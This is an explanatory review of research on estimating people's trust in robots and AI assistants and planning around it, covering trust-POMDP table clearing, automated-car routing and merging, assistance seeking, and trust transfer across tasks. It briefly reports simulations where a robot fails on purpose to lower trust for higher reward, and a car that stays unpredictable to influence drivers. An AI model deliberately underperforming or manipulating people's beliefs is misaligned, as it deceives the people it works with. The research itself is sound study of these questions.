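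Another problem is that the labels record which motion a person preferred, which the researchers acknowledge isn't a direct measure of trust. Someone may prefer a motion just because it is quicker. The most influential indicator, reaction time, also depends on the robot's speed, because the formula divides the person's delay by the duration of the arm's movement. A one-second delay scores 0.2 when the movement takes 5 seconds and 0.1 when it takes 10, so the classifier could partly be detecting how fast the arm moved.

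The most useful finding for anyone designing such a system is that the link between attention and preference differed from person to person. Across the group, a marked drop in attention to the task usually went with a preference for the new motion, perhaps a sign of confidence. This pattern was strong for participant 14, but participant 6 showed the opposite, paying closer attention when preferring the new motion. An estimator that applied the group's rule to participant 6 would move its trust estimate in the wrong direction. Campagna and colleagues propose weighting the indicators separately for each user and feeding the score back into the robot's movements, but they have only planned that closed loop.

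### Matching a group and tracking a person

The S-shaped curve that Mangalindan and colleagues found between estimated and reported trust describes group medians. They dropped one participant who had given the same rating every time, then averaged each remaining participant's ratings and estimates over sets of three trials. They fitted the curve to the median estimate at each level of reported trust.

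A curve like that can appear even if the estimates don't follow anybody's changes in trust. Here is an invented example with two people.

| | Reported trust | Estimated probability of high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Person A, early | 7 | 95% |
| Person A, late | 9 | 85% |
| Person B, early | 2 | 20% |
| Person B, late | 4 | 10% |

Person A trusts the robot more than person B, so high ratings go with high estimates overall. But for both people, the estimate falls as trust rises. Medians also don't show how widely individual estimates vary. Mangalindan and colleagues compared the estimates with ratings from the same people whose choices they had used to fit the model. A stricter test would leave each person out of the fitting in turn, then check whether the estimate rises and falls with that person's ratings.

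Srinivasan and Thomason came closer to that. They tuned their estimators on 45 sessions of 30 questions each and tested them on 30 other sessions, which contained 900 interactions. The five estimators were simple:

| Estimator | What it computes | Correlation with reported trust | F1 for high trust | F1 for low trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent accuracy | The assistant's accuracy on the last five questions | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
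| Capability gap | The assistant's accuracy so far minus that of the user's first answers | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Smoothed outcomes | A running score that rises with right answers and falls with wrong ones | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Confidence-weighted outcomes | The same score, with confident answers counting for more | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Fitted regression | A linear equation for the change in trust after each question | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

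The running score works like this:

Score(t) = r · outcome(t) + (1 − r) · Score(t−1)

The outcome is +1 if the assistant was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r sets how quickly old results lose influence. With r = 0.2 and a starting score of 0, a right answer raises the score to 0.2, and a wrong answer after that lowers it to −0.04.

Even at the best correlation, 0.51, the estimates account for about a quarter of the variation in reported trust. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines two proportions: how many of the flagged moments were truly high-trust (or low-trust), and how many of the true ones the estimator flagged. An estimator scores 0.5 if half its flags are right and it finds half of the real cases. But if a third of all moments were low-trust, flagging every moment would also score 0.5, without distinguishing low-trust moments from the rest. An assistant that offered extra reasons based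 on these estimates would often do so at the wrong time.

The same study also found that reported trust correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with how often users switched to the assistant's answer. This is consistent with the results above because the correlation compares average switching rates at each level of trust, and averaging removes most of the variation between single decisions. Suppose people switch 70% of the time when their trust is 9 and 20% of the time when it is 3. These averages are far apart, but seeing one switch only multiplies the odds that a person's trust is 9 rather than 3 by 3.5.

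The estimators could probably be improved. Four of the five ignore whether the user followed the assistant's advice, which is the main evidence in the Bayesian example and in OPTIMo's interventions. They also ignore how long she hesitated and what she wrote.

Few of these estimators have been tested in a closed loop with people. The assistant that Srinivasan and Thomason tested adapted to reported ratings instead, and Mangalindan and colleagues leave a real-time experiment to future work. The clearest exception among the recent work is *When To Seek Help* (2024), which fitted a trust model to data from one experiment and used it to derive a policy for when a robot should ask for assistance. The model estimated trust from behavior, chiefly whether people intervened. In a second experiment, the policy led to a better team score than one that did not account for trust. This result gives some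 support to the trust model, but a model that tracked only people's willingness to leave the robot alone could have produced the same gain.

### What a chat assistant can infer

In an ordinary chat, users respond to an answer by writing another message, not by pressing a button to accept or reject it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from two collections of real conversations, one of chats that people had shared publicly and one of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to contribute. A language model sorted the users' messages into checking (asking for evidence or confirmation, such as "Are you sure?"), challenging (disputing the answer) and accepting (carrying on without doing either).

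About three-quarters of the replies followed an answer that contained something to check, and in 28.7% of these the user checked or challenged it. Biswas and Lin note that the labels mark visible acts, "not private trust", so a user who confirmed the answer in another tab counts as accepting it, as does one who never considered whether it was right. The labels have been only partly validated. One person reviewed 200 replies in each category and agreed with the model on 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, but nobody has measured how many such replies the model missed.

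A challenge isn't a reliable sign of distrust either. Conversations with a lot of checking and challenging were more common when people asked for technical help (14.0% of longer conversations) than for help with writing (5.2%). Someone who writes that the code still crashes is disputing the answer, but she may fully expect the assistant to fix it. An assistant would have to compare her with other people doing the same kind of task before drawing conclusions about her trust from the complaint.

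The assistant's wording also affects the user's reply. After a refusal, the ratio of challenges to acceptances was about twice as high as after other answers, adjusting for factors such as topic and length. An estimator that ignores the refusal would attribute the whole reaction to the user. Users also had little to check. In the released records, 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A user who doesn't ask for evidence may trust the answer, or may see no easy way to check it.

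Even with these factors known, the next reply is hard to predict. Predictions based on features of the assistant's answer reached an AUC of 0.551, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those based on the opening topic, the purpose of the request and the position in the conversation reached 0.592. These are predictions of visible behavior, and inferring an attitude from that behavior adds another source of error.

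Users who had questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one. Most of that link comes from differences between whole conversations. Within a single conversation, estimates of how much one challenge raises the chance of another range from −2.9 to +7.6 points, depending on the method and the length of the conversations. This suggests that a chat assistant could notice fairly early that a conversation is a skeptical one. It would have much more trouble detecting that the user's trust had dropped two messages ago, which a trust-adaptive system needs to know.

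Srinivasan and Thomason suggest training language models to estimate trust from the conversation so far. The collections that Biswas and Lin used contain no trust ratings, so they can't be used to check such an estimate. A short trust question after a random sample of replies would provide those ratings, as long as users were told why the assistant was asking.

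## Planning a robot's actions around a person's trust

An estimate of trust is useful only if it changes what the system does next. The best-known planner that uses such an estimate is the trust-POMDP, which controls a robot arm clearing a table while a person watches and can stop it. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues presented the first version in *Planning with trust for human-robot collaboration* (2018) and published an extended version in 2020 that also covers robots that fail.

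### Trust in place of the whole history

To plan ahead, the robot has to predict whether the person will step in. Her decision could depend on everything she has seen so far, and the number of possible histories grows quickly. With five objects, three of them identical, and a robot that never fails, a session can already unfold in 640 ways (20 orders of picking up the objects, each with 32 patterns of intervention). Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by letting trust stand in for the history:

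P(person's action | table, robot's action, history) = P(person's action | table, robot's action, trust)

The planner then has to consider only 112 combinations of 16 possible table layouts and seven levels of trust. This assumes that two people with the same trust act alike, whatever their past experience with the robot. That is doubtful if one of them has just watched the robot drop a can, because she now has a particular reason to worry about cans. Chen and colleagues list the use of a single trust level as a limitation of the model.

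Each state in the trust-POMDP combines the visible objects still on the table with the person's trust, which the robot can't observe directly. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the seven trust levels and updates it after each object, using the linear trust dynamics model and whether the person stepped in. The SARSOP algorithm computes an approximately optimal policy.

The reward depends only on what happens to the objects, so higher trust helps the robot only by making the person less likely to intervene later.

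### The choice to let the robot take the glass

The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot moves toward one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or picks up that object herself. The team earns these points:

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

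The trust-behavior model has two stages. An S-shaped curve, fitted separately for each object, first turns the person's trust into her believed success rate b, the chance she gives the robot of handling that object. The expected reward of letting the robot continue is then b times the reward for success plus (1 − b) times the reward for failure. Stepping in is always worth 0, so the model gives

P(let the robot continue) = 1 / (1 + e^(−expected reward))

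If she believes that the robot will succeed with the glass 60% of the time, the expected reward is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8, and she lets it continue with a probability of 14%. The same calculation for all three objects gives:

| Believed success rate | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 71% | 80% | 86% |

Even someone certain that the robot will drop the bottle lets it try half the time, because dropping a bottle carries no penalty. With a wary person, the robot can therefore show its ability on the bottles before it reaches for the glass.

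Suppose that only one bottle and the glass remain, and that the robot never drops anything. The person believes its success rate is 0.75 for both objects, and watching one success would raise this to 0.9. If the robot reaches for the glass first, she lets it continue half the time, so the glass is worth 1.5 points on average, and the bottle adds about 0.7. If it takes the bottle first, the bottle is worth the same, but the glass is worth 2.2 because in most cases she has already seen a success. Taking the bottle first therefore raises the average total from 2.2 points to 2.9. If she believed the success rate was 0.9 from the start and never changed her mind, the order would make no difference.

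However, the robot learns more about the person's trust from the glass. If she steps in at the glass, the odds that she believes the robot's success rate is 0.6 rather than 0.9 increase by a factor of about six, compared with only 1.2 if she steps in at a bottle.

The table also shows a weakness of the formula. At a believed success rate of 0.9, it predicts that people are more willing to let the robot carry the glass than a bottle. It also predicts that someone certain that the robot can carry the bottle would still pick it up herself 27% of the time, because so few points are at stake.

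### How the model was learned

Chen and colleagues gathered ratings and choices from 222 online participants in two sessions, one in which the robot always succeeded and one in which it often failed. In half the trials the robot followed one of a few preset orders, and in the other half it chose objects at random. Each trust rating was the average of answers to four questions about how much people could predict the robot, count on it, have faith in it in similar situations and trust it overall.

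In the fitted model, a failure reduced trust more among people who had trusted the robot more. Trust stayed the same or fell slightly when the person intervened.

To check whether trust helped to predict interventions, the researchers then compared the trust-based model with a trust-free model, in which the believed success rate for each object never changes. The trust-based model had a log-likelihood of −153.37 and the trust-free model −156.40. A higher log-likelihood (closer to zero here) means that a model makes the observed choices more probable.

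The trust-based model's log-likelihood is only slightly better than the trust-free model's, by 3.03 points. The trust-based model has two coefficients for each object where the trust-free model has a single number, so it has at least three more parameters. Under the Akaike criterion, a common rule of thumb, each extra parameter should raise the log-likelihood by at least one point, and this gain barely meets that standard. Some of the gain may also reflect stable differences between people rather than changes in anyone's trust, because the trust-free model treats everyone alike.

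### The two experiments

The comparison robot followed a policy that Chen and colleagues call myopic. Its planner used the trust-free model, in which a person is equally likely to intervene on an object at any point in the session. The order of the objects then affects the total reward only because later rewards are discounted by 1% per step. The myopic robot therefore took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass, then the can and then the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last.

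Participants rated their trust throughout, but the robot did not use the ratings. Participants in the online experiment watched videos and chose whether to intervene, while those in the laboratory worked beside a real robot arm. Each person experienced only one of the two policies.

| | Online | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 | 20 |
| Test of the difference in total reward | F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006 | F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004 |
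| Fall in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Fall in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |

The trust-POMDP teams earned significantly more in both experiments. Based on the F-tests, the choice of policy accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores online and 38% with the real robot. The 38% figure is imprecise because each group had only ten people.

Average reported trust did not differ significantly between the two policies, even though people stepped in less often with the trust-POMDP robot. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones. People who let the myopic robot take the glass at the start gained a lot of trust when it succeeded, which offset the effect on the average of those who stopped it. The trust-POMDP robot had the advantage of reaching for the glass after people had already seen it succeed several times.

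The experiments don't show how much the running estimate of trust contributed, because neither included a robot that took the objects from safest to riskiest with everyone, without estimating trust. Such a robot might have done nearly as well.

A more serious limit is that the robot never failed in either experiment, so every intervention was a mistake and every rise in trust was warranted. A robot that merely made people passive would have scored just as well.

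Chen and colleagues studied failures only in simulation. When the robot had a 90% chance of breaking the glass, the computed policy was to reach for the glass first, because people are most likely to step in at the start. In other simulations the robot failed on purpose to lower people's trust, and it earned more reward than a robot that tried to maximize trust.

### Choosing a route

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues applied the same method to an automated car's routes in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021). They asked 100 people online whether they would take over as the car approached a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. Including trust raised the log-likelihood of the predictions from −446.83 to −359.37, a far larger improvement than for the table.

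On the example map, the trust-based planner chose a route where the driver met the truck first, then an empty stretch, the obstacle, and finally the pedestrian. The trust-free planner chose a route with the pedestrian first and the truck last. In a driving simulator, with 11 people on each route, those on the trust-based route took over driving less often and earned a higher reward (F(1,20) = 9.14, significant at the 1% level).

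The car never failed here either, and the researchers left crashes out of the online videos for ethical reasons, so they had no data on how a failure would change trust. Success did not always build trust in the simulator. On the trust-based route, average trust rose up to the end of the empty stretch, then fell at the obstacle and again at the pedestrian, although nothing went wrong. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the harder incidents themselves lowered it.

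### A robot that fails and can ask for help

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, tested a planner with a robot that sometimes failed. The robot was the shelf-clearing one from the previous section, whose policy beat one that ignored trust. It succeeded on 97% of easy pickups and 75% of hard ones, in which an obstacle blocked the direct path. Before each pickup, it could try alone or ask the person to steer the arm. The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded, 1 if it asked for help and none if the person interrupted it, and lost 4 if it failed.

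The researchers fitted a model with two levels of trust to the choices of 33 people. On hard pickups, people with high trust let the robot try 94% of the time, and people with low trust 43% of the time. Trying alone is worth 1.25 points (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4) if nobody interrupts, so it is worth about 1.18 points with a high-trust person and 0.54 with a low-trust one. Asking is always worth 1 point.

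These values are equal when the belief in high trust is about 0.73. The full POMDP solution uses the same threshold. The robot should ask for help on hard pickups unless its belief in high trust exceeds this value, and it should never ask on easy ones. Planning many steps ahead therefore barely changed the policy, since a robot that estimated trust in the same way but considered only the next pickup would have used the same rule.

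A second experiment compared this policy with one that never asked for help, which is the best choice for a planner that ignores trust. Eighteen people worked with both, for 40 pickups each. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007).

The gap is larger than the fitted model can explain. The model predicts an average of about 76 points for a robot that never asks and about 81 for one that nobody ever interrupts, unless people can tell in advance which attempts will fail. People may have interrupted the robot that never asked more often than the first experiment suggested, or that robot may have had bad luck with its random failures.

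Reported trust was also higher after the trust-aware policy, averaging 50.7 on a questionnaire, compared with 44.9 after the other policy (p = 0.034) and 44 before the experiment. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help makes the robot look cautious. But the robot had a 75% chance of success on every hard pickup and asked because of its estimate of the person's trust, so anyone who took the request as a sign that this pickup was unusually risky would have been wrong.

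This experiment is a stronger test than the table or car experiments because some interventions did prevent failures. But the scoring still favored relying on the robot. Letting it try a hard pickup earned 1.25 points on average and interrupting it earned nothing, so a person who always let the robot try would have scored higher than one who often intervened.

### Adding intent and capability

Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, replaced the single level of trust with beliefs about particular abilities. Their planner, the TICC-POMDP (Trust-Intent-Capability-Calibration POMDP), is for a robot that helps someone who can't tell it directly what she wants. Its hidden state has three parts:

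- the person's goal, such as which of several shopping lists she is working from
- her capabilities, meaning the chance that each of her actions succeeds
- her beliefs about the robot's capabilities

Lee and colleagues expected trust to follow when both partners have accurate beliefs about each other. They measured it with questionnaires and did not include it as a variable in this model.

Estimating goals and capabilities together keeps a robot from mistaking something a person can't do for something she doesn't want. If the person never picks up a bottle of cleaning fluid, a robot that assumes she can do everything will conclude that the fluid isn't on her list. The TICC-POMDP robot can also consider that she is unable to pick it up, in which case it should fetch the bottle itself.

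The model represents beliefs about capability with counts of successes and failures, much like the Beta model of trust. The robot keeps these counts for the person's actions. It also estimates the counts she would keep for the robot's actions, assuming she reasons the same way.

The reward has a second component that the trust-POMDP lacks. At every step, the robot earns a bonus for the overlap between what the person believes about its capabilities and what they really are. For an action that either succeeds or fails, the overlap is

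min(true success rate, believed success rate) + min(true failure rate, believed failure rate)

If the robot succeeds 80% of the time and the person believes it succeeds 50% of the time, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If she believes it succeeds 95% of the time, the overlap is 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85. The bonus falls by the same amount for each point of error in either direction, so it rewards correcting overestimates of the robot's ability as much as underestimates. The designers have to know the robot's true success rates to compute the bonus.

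The robot can correct a person's overestimate of its abilities without dropping anything, because it can deliberately signal that it can't do something. In the experiment with people, it did this by hovering above an item it couldn't grasp. The planner chooses actions by simulating many ways the task could continue from the current situation, which allowed it to handle simulated shopping tasks with more than ten billion world states.

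Lee and colleagues recruited 28 people to fill shopping lists with a real robot, over five rounds of six turns each. The person could not pick up the cleaning fluid, and the robot could not pick up small sweets. Half of the yellow cups were faulty, with marks visible only under ultraviolet light, so the person picked a good one 50% of the time and the robot 80%. Half of the participants worked with the TICC-POMDP robot, and the others worked with a robot that inferred the shopping list but had no model of capabilities and no calibration bonus.

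Over the last three rounds, the TICC-POMDP teams earned significantly higher rewards (t(22) = 3.474, p = 0.002), though individually only the fourth round showed a significant difference. Participants' beliefs about what the TICC-POMDP robot could do also became more accurate over the rounds. The experiment can't show whether the gain came from the model of capabilities, the calibration bonus or the signals, because the comparison robot lacked both the model and the bonus, which encourages the signals.

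The evidence on trust is weaker. After the last round, participants with the TICC-POMDP robot agreed more strongly that they trusted it to collaborate (p = 0.037), but the other three of the four questions showed no significant difference. The researchers also removed four people who said the robot was worse than they were at picking up the cleaning fluid, even though participants couldn't pick it up at all. Those people may have been careless, or they may have held the kind of false belief about the robot that the planner was meant to correct.

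### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved toward repeated encounters and people who don't share the robot's goal. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) describes a planner that lets an automated car influence human drivers by using its movements as signals. Its model assumes a driver's trust never changes, and its evidence comes only from simulation.

In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) studied an automated car that repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. If the car always gives way, the driver learns this and stops letting it in. The planner therefore estimates how likely the driver thinks the car is to yield, on a scale from 0 (assertive) to 1 (defensive). It also estimates the driver's current driving strategy, which changes faster than this belief.

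The planner uses a weight between 0 and 1 to balance two conflicting costs. The influence cost is lowest when the driver is unsure what the car will do, because uncertain drivers tend to be cautious. The trust cost is lowest when she can confidently predict that the car will accommodate her. A separate limit excludes movements with too high a risk of collision or of failing to merge.

Thirty people drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, completing 20 merges against each of three versions. One version used only the trust cost and another only the influence cost. The adaptive version used the influence cost when its recent merging success rate was below 60% or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield, and otherwise used the trust cost.

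| Median rating, 1 to 7 | Trust cost only | Adaptive | Influence cost only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trusted this AV to behave safely" | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| "I felt comfortable driving alongside" it | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The adaptive version held drivers back about as well as the version designed only to influence them (p = 0.811), and people trusted it significantly more (p = 0.0128). Its median trust rating was still below the middle of the scale, and it was less comfortable than the version designed only to gain trust. Mun and colleagues accept the loss of comfort to keep drivers from exploiting the car.

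In simulation, a car that was assertive but predictable did no better than one that always accommodated the driver, and the researchers conclude that the car's influence comes from its unpredictability. This result is hard to interpret because they had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when uncertain and aggressive when it could predict the car. The study with people did not include an assertive, predictable car.

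The trust-POMDP's table-clearing robot uses trust to get a person to accept help that benefits them both, whereas BAIT's merging car gives up some trust to make another driver yield. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes that teams aim to keep trust sufficient for the task at hand, instead of only repairing it after mistakes. Its framework continually measures signs of trust, adapts the robot's behavior to them, and varies the robot's autonomy while leaving value judgments to people.

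## How trust carries over from one task to another

A person who has watched a robot carry three bottles safely may still not trust it with a wine glass, and may have no idea whether it could drive a car. The table-clearing planner represents her trust as a single number, so any success raises it for all objects at once. The shopping planner by Lee and colleagues instead tracks each of the robot's actions separately, so watching the robot pick up one item doesn't change the modeled belief about any other item. In experiments, people's trust carries over partly from one task to another.

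### What people infer from two demonstrations

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested how trust carries over between tasks with 32 people in two settings. In one, a real mobile robot with an arm did household tasks, either picking up objects such as a soda bottle or a lemon, or navigating a room. In the other, an automated car parked and drove through junctions and roundabouts in virtual reality.

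Each setting had 12 tasks. Participants sorted them into four equal groups by kind and difficulty, so the comparisons used each person's own sense of what was hard. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the robot to do three of the tasks. Next they watched it attempt two other tasks from one group, and it either succeeded at both or failed at both. The failures were mild, such as missing the object or driving to the wrong place. Finally they rated the same three tasks again. One matched the demonstrations in kind and difficulty, one only in kind and one only in difficulty.

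Trust carried over much more between similar tasks. In the household setting, people's final trust in an untried task differed from their trust in the demonstrated task by an average of 0.28 points if the tasks were of the same kind and 1.78 points if they were not. The demonstrations also changed trust more for tasks of the same kind, but they changed trust in the other kind too, so people treated the two kinds as at least somewhat related.

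After successes, trust carried over more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. In the driving setting, trust in the demonstrated task differed from trust in an easier task by an average of 1.25 points, and from trust in a harder task by 2.43 points. For the household setting, the paper reports the opposite pattern (2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones) but draws the same conclusion, so the two numbers are probably swapped. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more to harder tasks, but this result was not statistically significant.

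Participants' scores on a general trust questionnaire correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the demonstrations. The correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks of the other kind, where the scores account for about a quarter to a third of the variation in trust. The participants saw only two demonstrations and had nothing at stake, so the study can't show how trust spreads over weeks of use.

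### Trust as a function over tasks

Soh and colleagues replace the single number with a function. It takes a task as input and returns a trust value between 0 and 1, and each success or failure changes the whole function. To predict trust in a task that nobody has rated, the model needs to know which tasks resemble it, and it gets this from words:

1. The software takes a short description, such as "Pick and place a glass cup", and looks up a word vector for each word. This is a list of 50 numbers, learned from large collections of text, that is similar for words used in similar ways. It averages the lists.
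2. A learned projection turns the average into a point in a smaller space. The researchers fitted the projection to people's ratings, so that tasks lie close together if trust in one goes with trust in the other.
3. The model computes trust from the task's position and from the outcomes the person has seen.

The Gaussian-process version assumes the person has an uncertain score for every possible task. The correlation between the scores for two tasks shrinks as exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the tasks. The model updates all the scores by Bayes' rule after each outcome and uses an S-shaped curve to turn each score into a trust value.

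A small example shows how one observation spreads. Suppose that a person's trust with a bottle and her trust with a glass are equally uncertain (they have equal spread) and have a correlation of 0.8. When she sees evidence about the bottle only, her trust with the glass changes by

change for glass = correlation × (spread for glass / spread for bottle) × change for bottle

If a success raises her trust in the robot to handle the bottle by 0.20, her trust in it to handle the glass rises by 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16. A task twice as far from the bottle as the glass has a correlation of 0.8⁴, or 0.41, with the bottle, so her trust in the robot on that task rises by only 0.08. If she had already seen the robot handle many glasses, the spread for the glass would be smaller, and her trust would rise less. In the full model, this arithmetic applies to the scores, so the changes in trust follow it only roughly.

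The correlation between two tasks is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why success carries over better to easier tasks. The researchers tried two remedies. One gives tasks different starting scores, with lower scores for tasks people think are hard. The other starts the model with a made-up success and a made-up failure at learned positions in the task space, to represent what the average person already believes. The second remedy predicted people's ratings better.

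The neural version stores trust as a list of numbers. To estimate trust in a task, it multiplies each number by the matching number in the task's list, adds the products and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. After each outcome, a recurrent network, which keeps information from earlier inputs, updates the trust list by a rule learned from the data. The combined version makes the Bayesian update and then adds a correction from a small neural network.

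### How much better the predictions are

Soh and colleagues tested the models on people left out of the fitting, and separately on tasks left out of the fitting. They compared the models with one that has a single overall trust value and linear updates similar to those in OPTIMo. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
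|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust never changes | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| One overall trust value | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Gaussian process | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Gaussian process with made-up experiences | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Neural | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Combined | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

The combined model's errors are 13% to 27% smaller than those of the single-value model, but they are still large, at roughly one point on the seven-point scale.

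It is less clear how much of the gain comes from predicting how trust carries over between tasks. The plain Gaussian process uses the task space, but for new people its predictions are only slightly better than the single-value model's in the household setting and no better in driving. Most of the improvement appears once the model includes prior expectations. The test also counted ratings people gave before any demonstration, so a model can score well just by learning that people doubt a robot's ability to handle lemons. A fairer comparison would have used a model with a separate starting value for each task and a single update for all of them.

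Describing tasks in words can also lead the model to wrong trust estimates. After one run in which the robot steered around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model gave sensible trust values of 0.86 for "Go to the table" and 0.61 for picking up a banana, but 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". The word vectors contain nothing about physical limits, so Soh and colleagues suggest using richer task features.

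### Tasks that look alike to people but not to the machine

Even a perfect trust function would describe only what people expect. The machine's actual strengths may not match those expectations, and for general-purpose language models they often don't. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize from one answer to another. Each person estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 kinds of test, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

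For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. Wrong answers affected estimates more than right ones did. A predictor trained on the data put the chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Some of the resulting expectations were wrong. Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, correctly tracked which position each soccer player held after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it failed. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly and then got a plain arithmetic problem wrong.

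A model that can do more may serve people worse if they overestimate what else it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic problems, and it always answers correctly. If she concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it answers correctly two-thirds of the time.

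Tests of eight real models showed a hint of this. For users willing to rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. For users who required 99% confidence, it fitted worst, scoring 0.379, while the best model, which was much smaller, scored 0.392. That gap is small, and the expectations came from the trained predictor, not from people asked about each model. All the models are from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

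Two experiments from 2026 show how people respond to uneven performance by AI tools whose errors the researchers controlled. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated assistant for three unrelated tasks. It was right 30% of the time at checking grammar, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. People did ten trials per task, in varying order, and saw the correct answer after each trial.

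People carried some of their trust from one task to the next. Those who ended a task with a 10-point higher estimate of how often the assistant was right started the next task with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions believing the assistant was right 85% of the time would begin the next task 15 to 20 points more confident in it than someone who finished the grammar task believing it was right 35% of the time. Within a task, people changed their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes.

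Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational benchmark, which is too strict. The same system did all three tasks, so poor results on one are some evidence about the others, as in the correlation example. The open question is whether a carryover of 30% to 40% is too much for the assistants people really use. It may be, since *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

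Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether errors on easy tasks reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. They showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth $0.50 if the tool succeeded. Bids averaged $0.27 after one error and $0.21 after five. They averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

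This is surprising, because a person who fails at something easy usually looks incompetent at everything harder. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which Raux and Dreyfuss found lower estimates of accuracy after easy errors. They explain their own result by arguing that a tool that fails on all the simplest diagrams is odd but easy to learn. The bids also responded weakly to the errors. At the observed success rates, the value of a chance to use the tool fell from $0.45 to $0.25, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the tool.

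*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that what people gain from an uneven system depends on whether they can find the areas where it is reliable, as well as on its average quality.

### Capability and intention

People also consider whether a machine is trying to do what they want. A passenger may believe that an automated car can handle any road and still suspect that it will drive less safely to arrive early. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, used a simulated drone to separate beliefs about capability from beliefs about intention. Over five rounds of searching for targets, 200 participants either let the drone choose a location or gave up points to steer it themselves. The drone was either good or bad at flying in poor weather, and either cautious or risk-seeking.

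Participants then faced two new tasks without seeing any outcomes. Mapping needed the same flying skill as searching but involved no choice between safe and risky locations, while fire-fighting needed a different skill but involved the same choice about risk. Beliefs about the drone's skill changed less from searching to mapping (0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1) than from searching to fire-fighting (0.17). Beliefs about its risk preference changed less from searching to fire-fighting (0.16) than from searching to mapping (0.22). These differences are modest but statistically significant, and they suggest that the two beliefs carry over separately.

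Both beliefs helped predict who would hand over control. A model with overall trust alone was 82 points worse than the full model on the Akaike criterion. The effect of the belief about intention depended on the person's own attitude to risk. People who preferred risky choices were more willing to delegate to a drone they thought preferred them too, while cautious people were less willing to delegate to such a drone.

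People can misjudge what a machine will choose, as well as what it can do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. Their predictions were much closer to people's average choices than to GPT-4o's.

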